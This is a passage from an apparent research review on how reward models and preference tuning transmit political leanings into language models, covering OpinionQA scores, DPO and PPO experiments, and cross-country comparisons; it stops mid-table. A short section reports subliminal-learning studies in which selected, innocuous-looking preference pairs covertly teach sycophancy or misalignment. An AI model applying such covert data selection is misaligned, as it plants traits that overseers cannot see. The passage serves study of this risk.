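The result can also change with the scale of the reward model's scores. The 55% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. Multiplying every score by 11 would keep the answers in the same order but raise the probability of supporting caps to 90%, matching the first group exactly. A reward model whose scores are close together will therefore tend to resemble groups with evenly spread opinions, whichever answers it favours. This may have affected the survey result, because groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked among the worst matches. People with less formal education may have ranked well partly because their answers were more evenly spread, although the study doesn't test this.

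The questions also differ. The surveys cover science, personal relationships and other subjects with no clear left and right, such as whether robots will take over the respondent's job. The format may matter too. In the survey test, the reward model's input was a question, a numbered list of options and then one of the options as the answer. Elle found that varying this format didn't change the ranking of the answers, but checked this on only one question, and the set has 493.

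The best-matching groups are also a poor guide to who rated the answers, because a reward model can resemble a group that had no part in its training. Most of the HH-RLHF raters had a degree, for example, and no developer is known to have recruited mainly less educated Southerners.

UltraRM-13b had the strongest left lean on political statements, but in another of Elle's tests it favoured stereotyped sentences across all demographic groups. The test had reward models score stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences about the same person, such as an Arab man described as a terrorist or as a pacifist. Most left-leaning raters would presumably reject the stereotyped sentences, so this result makes it even harder to assign the model a single political identity.

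Elle also tried to shift the reward models' leanings by adding a description of a person before each question, such as their age, income or political party. This had little effect and did not reliably bring the scores closer to the views of that person's group. In this format, at least, the leanings depended much more on the model than on the person described. This resembles imprinting in that the leanings stay much the same whoever the user is, but they need not come from raters.

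### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it to score answers instead of writing them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the starting model's leanings remain after this training.

Researchers tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. For each prompt, they ranked possible one-word answers by reward, then compared words about agency, meaning individual goals and abilities ("freedom", "success"), with words about communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

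Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just how common the words are. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 5 and 0 for Gemma and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama.

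The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma base models gave to these words, before any tuning on preference labels. The ten reward models came from several developers, so differences in their preference data could also have contributed. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models in pairs, one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with identical settings and labels within each pair. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a much larger one.

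During training on the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. Models trained on more comparisons ended closer together, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. The choice of dataset had little effect.

This number may not apply to other models or values. When the researchers added reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma, the gap between Qwen and Llama remained at the largest sample size. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write, and it may also preserve the model's leanings. In their own models, Christian and colleagues updated only a small set of added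 parameters, a common way to save computing power. Full training on the same data might remove more of the difference.

By this standard, some preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and the one Meta collected for Llama 2, are large enough to matter. But most of the comparisons in a dataset are unrelated to any given opinion. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons might include only a handful about rent caps, in which case the base model could have much more influence on that question than the dataset's size suggests.

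A small number of relevant labels can strongly affect a reward model if they consistently favour the same kind of answer. In Chatbot Arena, raters often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 1,000 of the pairs that showed this most clearly. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, where guessing would give 25%. A model trained after the swap picked it in 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. Base models therefore don't prevent reward models from learning what raters prefer. How much reward models learn seems to depend on how relevant and consistent the labels are.

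In the earlier formula, the starting model's views affect the result because tuning multiplies the model's starting odds. If the reward model inherits the same leaning, those views also affect the reward. Suppose the inherited leaning lowers the score of answers for rent caps by 0.3 relative to answers against. The raters' labels alone would produce a gap of 0.66 in favour of caps, but the reward model's gap would be 0.36. At β = 5, an evenly split model would then side with caps 86% of the time after tuning, instead of 96%. If the leaning lowered the score by 0.8, the gap would become −0.14 and the share would fall to 34%, so tuning would move the model away from the view that most raters hold.

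These values are hypothetical, because Christian and colleagues compared the ranks of words and did not test political statements. Their results make it plausible that some of the left lean in public reward models comes from the base model. To find out how much of it does, researchers could repeat the experiment with the same labels and different base models, and then score the 13,855 pairs of statements.

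### How to isolate the raters' opinions

By the covariance formula, a reward model's scores can help predict which side tuning will favour, even if nobody knows where the reward model's lean came from. However, the scored answers must come from the starting model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and pollsters wrote the survey options, so a high score for one of them doesn't guarantee that tuning will make a model express that view.

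To find out whether the lean came from the raters, researchers need to compare reward models that differ in only one respect.

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely cause if the lean changes |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | The labels | Pretraining |
| Labels for truthfulness or for preference | The base model | Whatever raters reward besides accuracy |
| The raters, from pools with opposite opinions | The base model, prompts and answers | The raters' opinions |

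Christian and colleagues made the first of these comparisons for agency and communion. Fulay and colleagues nearly made the second, but their truthfulness models and the public reward models had different base models. Even with the same base model, that comparison would not separate the raters' opinions from their taste in tone and style.

The third comparison is the most informative about imprinting. Suppose 70% of one pool supports rent caps and 30% of another does, and that an inherited leaning lowers the score of answers for caps by 0.3 in both reward models. The reward gaps would be 0.36 and −0.96. Half the difference between them is 0.66, which is the contribution of the first pool's opinions, so an audit of the first model alone would understate its raters' influence by almost half. This assumes that the two influences add up, which may be only approximately true in real training.

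Community Alignment records raters' politics, so researchers could train separate reward models on the labels of its left-leaning and right-leaning raters. However, the raters started their own conversations, so the two groups would often have judged different answers to different questions. A difference between the two models could reflect what each group asked about, or sycophancy learned from raters who stated their views in the prompt.

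## Experiments that change the preference data and retrain the model

To isolate the effect of raters' opinions on a model's opinions, researchers have to train two copies of the same starting model on the same prompts and answers, with the same settings, and change only which answer in each pair is labeled as chosen. Pretraining, SFT and the wording of the answers then can't explain a difference between the copies. Comparing one model before and after preference tuning isn't enough, because tuning also changes how long the model's answers are and how often it refuses, and either change can affect how often it takes a side.

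Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so even two runs on identical labels produce slightly different models. Researchers need repeated runs or several starting models to know how large a difference to expect by chance.

Most experiments close to this design use real raters or measure political opinions, but not both.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

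Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person scored five AI answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. An uncensored open model wrote the answers, some of them under instructions to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, or with a focus on empathy or equality. The answers therefore probably differed in values more than ordinary samples from one model would.

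The groups rated differently, even after the researchers controlled for other traits.

| Raters compared | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men, against women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men, against women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives, against liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Conservatives, against liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Black raters, against White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
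| Black raters, against White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher |

These are differences in odds, although the paper often describes them as differences in the ratings. A 27% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of a higher rating to 56%. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness.

The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings for the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs from 0 to 1. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's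 ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's.

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so the political difference amounts to about five answers in every hundred. That is small in absolute terms, but it is more than half of the 0.083 by which training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score over the original models. The difference in toxicity between models trained on men's and women's ratings was smaller relative to the effect of training, at about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

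The political comparison uses little data. Only 208 participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative, so each side had at most 1,040 emotional-awareness ratings. Each person also rated a random selection of answers, so the two groups' datasets did not contain exactly the same text. Random selection shouldn't favour either group, but it adds noise.

In two of these comparisons, the raters who gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness produced the model that scored lower on it. Conservatives gave higher marks than liberals, and Black raters gave higher marks than White raters. This may be because DPO learns only from which answer has the higher rating. Suppose liberals give a warm answer 5 and a cold one 2, while conservatives give both answers 5. The liberals' ratings produce a label favouring the warm answer, but the conservatives' tie produces no label.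 If conservatives had instead given 5 and 4, their label would have been the same as the liberals'. Under this explanation, which the study did not test, generous rating matters only when it produces a tie.

Alternatively, the groups may mean different things by emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to the liberals'. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but the check doesn't show whether conservative experts would have agreed as often.

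The outcomes were tone and toxicity, not political opinions. A model that acknowledges users' feelings more often could still take the same side as before on abortion or parental leave. Ali and colleagues also found no significant spillover between the two qualities they measured. For instance, models trained on liberals' ratings for emotional awareness were not significantly less toxic than those trained on conservatives'. If a group's ratings have such narrow effects, a difference in tone is a poor guide to whether the models also differ in their politics.

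### Rating scales and majority votes

Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings to test two other choices that developers make, starting with the rating scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 in models trained on five-point ratings, by 0.225 with a three-point scale, and by 0.198 with a choice between "agree" and "disagree". The researchers derived the shorter scales from the five-point ratings instead of asking people again. The two-way version left out neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may come partly from having less data.

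The second choice was how to handle disagreement. Each answer had about three raters on average.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Took the average | 0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement is useful information, and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives. Keeping every rating apparently also gave the model more examples to learn from, while requiring full agreement left very few, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves only one rating per answer and still worked almost as well as keeping them all.

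The number of options may explain why majority voting did badly. If three raters choose 1, 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, no rating has a majority. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" was often one person's rating, and the two methods gave similar results. Averaging the same three ratings uses all of them and gives 2 after rounding. Three raters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so the result may not apply there. The experiment also did not test whether majority voting removes minority opinions from the tuned model.

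### How much ordinary preference data changes political stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning, and measured their stances on political and moral questions at regular intervals. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

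Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had large and rapid effects that depended on the example answers. The researchers used two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca, which another OpenAI model generated. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat made neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more common, and almost all of that change happened in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead made supportive answers 15 points more common. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset, since 72% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

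In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced answers. The models that wrote the example answers had already been tuned on human feedback at OpenAI, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may come from those earlier raters, though the experiment can't show how much.

The researchers next tuned the models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference. They concluded that this stage caused little or no change in stance, but their results for UltraFeedback are more mixed. The table gives the change in supportive answers, in percentage points.

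| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Most of these shifts are small next to the effects of SFT, except for the shifts of 20 and 27 points on climate change. In both of those cases, neutral answers fell by almost as much as supportive answers rose. If the starting model had learned from WildChat to avoid such questions, preference tuning may have made it more likely to answer them without reversing any opinion. The shifts also don't measure the influence of human raters, because GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels.

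Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In most pairs from the two datasets, both answers took nearly the same stance, which agrees with earlier audits.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for safety. Google DeepMind researchers applied SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. These models performed much like the finished products on safety tests, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They warn against applying this conclusion to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. The experiment did not concern political opinions, but it is further evidence that training after SFT may add less than its position as the final stage suggests.

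### Labels that always favour one side

To find out whether the data or the tuning methods were responsible for the small shifts, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap in values between the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics. For each prompt, another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The dataset had two versions with the same prompts and answers. One marked every supporting answer as chosen, and the other marked every opposing answer as chosen.

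The next table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of answers taking the side the labels favoured.

| Topic | Side the labels favoured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
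| Abortion | Opposition | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate change action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate change action | Opposition | +4 | +57 | +2 |

The full results in the paper's appendix show that on immigration, opposition rose by 46 points, as one would expect from labels favouring opposition, while support fell by 6 points. The main text incorrectly describes the 46-point change as a rise in support.

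The DPO results are the clearest evidence so far that preference labels can determine which side a model takes. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reversed the direction of the shift, as the theory predicts. The paper adds that DPO is much better at strengthening a stance the model already takes than at reversing it. That fits the Qwen model trained on WildChat, for which labels favouring support caused the larger shift on nine of the 11 topics. It fits the Llama model less well, since those labels caused the larger shift on only five.

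PPO barely moved either of these models, but it does not always protect a model from its raters' opinions. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO with labels favouring opposition made opposing answers 16 to 54 points more common, depending on the topic, and moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The appendix gives exactly the same shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model. One set is presumably a copying error, so the figures should count as evidence from a single model.

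Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But the penalty doesn't easily explain why PPO had a smaller effect than DPO. Their settings correspond to an optimization pressure β of 20 for PPO and 10 for DPO, so PPO should have moved the model further if both methods had reached the theoretical optimum for the same labels.

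The difference in learning rates, which control the size of each training step, seems more likely to matter. DPO's rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed earlier recommendations for each method, so they compared whole training setups, not just algorithms.

The other difference is that PPO learns from answers the model itself writes, while DPO learns directly from the answers in the dataset and so can teach the model a position it almost never takes. DPO reduced the Llama model's neutral answers on abortion by 86 percentage points, so at least 86% of its answers must have been neutral after SFT on WildChat. PPO therefore had few answers on either side to reinforce. Its reward model had also learned only from pairs of supportive and opposing answers, so it had not been trained to score neutral ones.

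These experiments probably overstate the effect of a real rater pool, because one side won every comparison. In the rent example, the side with 70% support among raters wins only 66% of comparisons. When one side always wins, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate of its lead, because a larger lead always fits the labels slightly better. How far the retrained model moves then depends heavily on when training stops.

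The synthetic dataset also differs from ordinary ones because nearly every pair contains opposing answers, and the labels always favour the same side. HH-RLHF might have little effect on stances because its raters seldom saw opposing answers, because they were divided when they did, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the synthetic answers and reversing 34% of the labels at random. If DPO still moved the model strongly towards the favoured side, the lack of opposing answers would be the more likely reason for the small effect of ordinary data.

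### Whether opinions pass through neutral conversations

In the experiments described so far, raters could transmit an opinion only by choosing an answer that expressed it. Their labels on recipes or travel plans might also carry political information. For example, supporters of rent caps might prefer a certain style of writing, and a model that learned this style might also adopt opinions that often appear with it in its pretraining text.

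An informal experiment with PRISM tested whether preference labels pass on the opinions of real raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. It used only conversations in which raters had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects, and trained one small model on each country's preferences with DPO. The models answered international survey questions, and no model's answers were reliably closer to the opinions of its own raters' country than to those of the other countries. The American and British models differed slightly in style, for instance in how often they used colons and question marks.

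This null result is weak evidence against the idea, because the starting model had only half a billion parameters, each country supplied only about 600 pairs, and nationality is a rough substitute for opinion. Still, there was no sign in the experiment that ordinary raters' politics pass into a model through neutral text in amounts a developer would notice.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a judge model told to love a certain animal could pass on some of that liking through its choices between neutral number sequences, although the effect varied by animal.

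*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary preference data. The researchers used a small model to score 740,000 existing comparisons and selected 25,000 that should teach either sycophancy or misalignment. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the trait. DPO on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in every model they trained, compared with DPO on a random selection.

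Both methods pick out faint patterns that a model can detect. Human raters don't choose answers in this way, so the results show that a model can pick up a leaning from such patterns, but not that it picks up raters' opinions this way. The second result may matter more to developers who filter their data with a model, since the filter could introduce a leaning that no rater had.

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change its political answers in ways unrelated to the views people associate with that subject. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each dataset had fewer than 100 example answers. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal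 model more liberal, and tested this by asking both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

Both models changed in much the same way. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, and they also supported abortion. Neither moved clearly left or right. They sometimes gave extreme answers, such as 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, where the original almost always gave 9. When asked to explain such answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

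The experiment used example answers instead of preference labels, so it doesn't test imprinting directly, but it does show why a comparison model is essential. If Terry had trained only the southern model, its increased support for gun rights could easily have been mistaken for a southern opinion, an explanation the coastal model rules out.

Fine-tuning on material closer to politics can produce a more predictable shift. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset called "Econ-Left" and compared its answers on OpinionQA with those of Democrats and Republicans. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the original model was closer to Democrats by 0.047. This gap was 0.072 after training on Econ-Left and 0.034 after training on a balanced version of the data. The gap widened with Econ-Left because the model's similarity to Republicans fell from 0.662 to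 0.628, while its similarity to Democrats fell only slightly, from 0.709 to 0.701.

### Survey answers in place of raters

The experiment that comes closest to testing political imprinting used opinion surveys to determine which replies were preferred. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, turned questions from OpinionQA into ordinary requests that did not state a view. A language model then wrote replies that each argued for one of the survey's options. For Democrats, the chosen reply argued for the option Democrats had picked most often, and the rejected reply argued for a different option. The researchers did the same for Republicans and for 11 other groups defined by gender, education, income or marital status.

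The two parties' datasets covered the same 939 questions and had 28,170 pairs each. The researchers started from four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained a separate version for each group, and tested it on 265 questions not in the training data. The table covers test questions on which groups' most common answers differed, and averages the results over all five kinds of group.

| Method | Matches its own group | Matches another group |
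|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| A one-line description of the group in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT on the chosen replies | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO on the pairs | 40.6% | 28.0% |

After DPO, models agreed more often with the group whose labels they were trained on and slightly less often with other groups. A general shift towards popular answers would have raised both figures. The difference was largest for political groups. Because the test questions were new and did not mention any group, the labels must have changed the models' default answers. However, some of the new questions may have closely resembled training questions, since both came from the same surveys.

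The original models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the Democratic versions improved more from the same number of labels, so the difference between the parties roughly doubled. A developer therefore can't assume that adding the same number of labels from each party will leave a model balanced.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models for sycophancy, using prompts that gave no hint of the user's group. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, in a pattern that differed between groups. Training on a group's opinions can therefore change how a model responds to users who state a view, but it evidently doesn't just make the model more agreeable in general.

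The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about human raters. The survey respondents never compared AI answers, so the experiment assumes rather than tests that people always choose replies that match their own beliefs. It also removes disagreement within each group. If 51% of Democrats had picked one of two options, all 30 pairs for that question would still have favoured it. Real Democratic raters would have produced almost evenly divided labels, and probably a much smaller shift.

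### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have trained models on comparisons of AI answers by raters with known political views and then measured the models' political opinions. Testing whether the raters' labels differ would not take an unusual amount of data. Suppose one pool of raters supports rent caps by 70% to 30%, another opposes them by the same margin, and raters follow their own view only 60% of the time. If both pools judged the same neutral prompts and equally good answers, the answer for caps would win 54% of comparisons in the first pool and 46% in the second. About 600 independent comparisons per pool would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per label, those comparisons would cost $1,200 to $12,000 in total.

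Training would probably take more labels, but the resulting difference between the models could be much easier to see than the difference between the pools. At β = 5, the formula predicts that two models that start out evenly split would side with caps 69% and 31% of the time after training. To test this, researchers would have to leave the labels as divided as the raters were. If they replaced each pool's choices with its majority choice before training, both datasets would become almost unanimous, and the experiment would once again measure the effect of labels that no real pool would produce.

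## Opinion polls given to models before and after tuning

Researchers can also study how tuning changes a model's views by giving the same opinion poll to a base model and its tuned version, then comparing both sets of answers with those of real groups of people. This requires no access to the raters or their labels, so it works even for models whose training data is secret. However, the difference between the two versions reflects everything the developer did in between, including supervised fine-tuning and any written rules.

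Later studies followed the approach of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Several of the experiments described earlier also use this collection, called OpinionQA.

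### How the match score works

The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option's letter, set aside any option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between this opinion distribution and a group's. This is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves along the scale. The match score for a question is

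1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

and the researchers averaged it over all questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Suppose a survey asks how much harm high rents do to a city. In one group, 40% answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". If a model always answers "a fair amount", matching the group would mean moving 40% of its answers one step to "a great deal", 20% one step to "not much" and 10% two steps to "not at all". The distance is 0.8 steps, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73.

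| The model's answers | Distance in steps | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Each option equally often | 0.5 | 0.83 |

In this example, answering at random scores higher than always giving the group's most popular answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model shares a group's opinions. A model's scores can also fall for every group at once simply because its answers become more one-sided.

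### What changed between two OpenAI models

The clearest contrast was between davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
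| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The base model, davinci, matched liberal and very conservative respondents about equally well. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched both groups less well, but the score fell twice as far for very conservative respondents, leaving a gap of 0.060 in favour of liberals. On a four-option question, that gap is about a fifth of the distance between adjacent options. Davinci was also closer to poorer respondents than to richer ones, and text-davinci-003 showed the reverse.

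Much of the general decline came from one-sided answers. The tuned model typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers had converged on the most common ones among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups. This fits the near-unanimity the theory predicts.

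Tuning that makes a model's answers more one-sided can also open a gap between groups' scores without changing which side the model takes. Suppose a base model supports rent caps 55% of the time on a two-option question, while 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support them. The model scores 0.85 with both groups. If tuning raises its support to 99%, the scores fall to 0.71 for liberals and 0.41 for conservatives, even though the model favoured caps before and after tuning. The OpinionQA scores therefore show that the tuned model was closer to liberals, but they can't show whether tuning created a liberal lean or strengthened a slight existing one.

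The lean also varied by topic. On religion, for example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

### The resemblance to InstructGPT's raters

The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models best matched those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid, and who were either not religious or belonged to religions other than Buddhism, Islam and Hinduism. Santurkar and colleagues observed that these groups resemble the young, mostly degree-holding raters in the InstructGPT survey. They warned that this doesn't mean their method had identified the real rater pool, because OpenAI has not disclosed what data or which crowdworkers it used for its commercial models.

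The survey also didn't cover politics, religion or income, the three most striking features of the favoured groups, so the comparison is incomplete. Hardly any InstructGPT raters were over 65, and the tuned models matched that age group's opinions poorly. But the base models, which no rater had influenced, also matched them poorly, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

Several other differences between davinci and text-davinci-003 could have caused the shift. OpenAI uses example answers as well as preference labels, and a liberal lean could have come from either. The two models belong to different generations, so their pretraining text may also differ. Neither dataset is public, so outsiders cannot rule these explanations out.

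In a rough comparison, AI21's models shifted in the same direction as OpenAI's after tuning, but by about half as much. The base model j1-grande matched very conservative respondents better than liberals by 0.019, while the tuned j1-grande-v2-beta matched liberals better by 0.010. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless describe the tuned model as similar to the base models. Both AI21 models matched poorer respondents better than richer ones. Tuning evidently doesn't have one fixed effect on a model's politics, but the study doesn't show which part of the two companies' methods made the difference.

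### Comparisons across countries

If raters' opinions enter a model, a mostly American pool of raters should move it towards American views. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested four chat models built on two open base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They compared seven countries, using 245 questions that pollsters had asked in all of them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more closely a model's answers matched those of Americans than those of people in another country. A negative number means the model's answers were closer to the other country's.

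| Other country | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other three chat models showed similar trends, and all four switched from being closer to Nigeria to being closer to the United States. The models' lean towards the United States over Germany and Australia did not change significantly, so they moved towards Western opinion in general more than towards specifically American views.

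Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preference labels. The other three models, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's labels. The shift therefore doesn't require human raters at the preference stage, though raters could still have influenced it indirectly, since OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 on human feedback. Meta has not released the version of Llama 2 Chat from after SFT but before preference tuning, so even for that model nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two stages.

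Ryan and colleagues also found a strong leaning in a reward model that didn't reach the tuned model. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, the reward model ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. Its ranking closely matched Americans' views of countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

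The tuned Starling model hardly shared this ranking of countries. Its own ranking, based on the probability it assigned to each answer, stayed close to that of the Mistral base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during tuning, so the reward had little opportunity to change the model's answers to them. The measure may also be insensitive, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on how common the country's name is. Still, the result suggests that a reward model alone is not a reliable guide to the tuned model's opinions.

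The questions in that study came from GlobalOpinionQA, a larger collection of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled the collection in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* and gave every question to a model that Anthropic had tuned with human feedback for helpfulness and with written principles for honesty and harmlessness. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

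The human feedback came mainly from North Americans, so the model's Western lean looks like what imprinting would produce. But when the researchers varied the amount of RLHF, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is some of the most direct evidence in these studies against a large effect of raters. However, it appears only in a footnote, without figures, and the raters may have judged few answers on the subjects in the surveys. Durmus and colleagues think the mostly English pretraining text and the English feedback are both likely causes of the lean, but they did not separate the effects of the two.

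The model's answers were also far more one-sided than those of any country's public. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave a strong economy a probability of about 1%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy.

### Base and tuned versions of the same open model

Open models remove one of the problems with the OpenAI comparison, because researchers can test a tuned model against the base model it was built from. Two studies from 2025 found a leftward shift after tuning. In *Only a Little to the Left*, the base models from three open families had bias scores around zero, while their instruction-tuned versions were clearly further left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* placed models on a scale of American voters. Three base models were near the centre, and their tuned versions were near the average for self-described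 strong Democrats.

That is a large shift, but a base model's position near the centre may reflect poor measurement. Base models often fail to answer a poll question properly, so *Only a Little to the Left* reports very uncertain estimates for them. The other study excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because its answers depended entirely on the order of the options.

Suppose a base model responds to the content of a question about rent caps only 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of two options at random. When it responds to the content, it picks the option in favor of caps 80% of the time. A poll would record 59% support. If SFT only taught the model to respond to the content every time, the poll would record 80%, a rise of 21 points with no change in the underlying lean. The three base models kept in the voter study gave the same top answer in over 85% of cases when the order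 of the options changed, so random answers are a less convincing explanation for those models.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' economic opinions with those of the public as a whole instead of placing the models on a left–right scale. Three pairs of base and tuned models played survey participants, and another model sorted their replies into the options of 59 four-option Pew questions. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so a lower number means a closer match.

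| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
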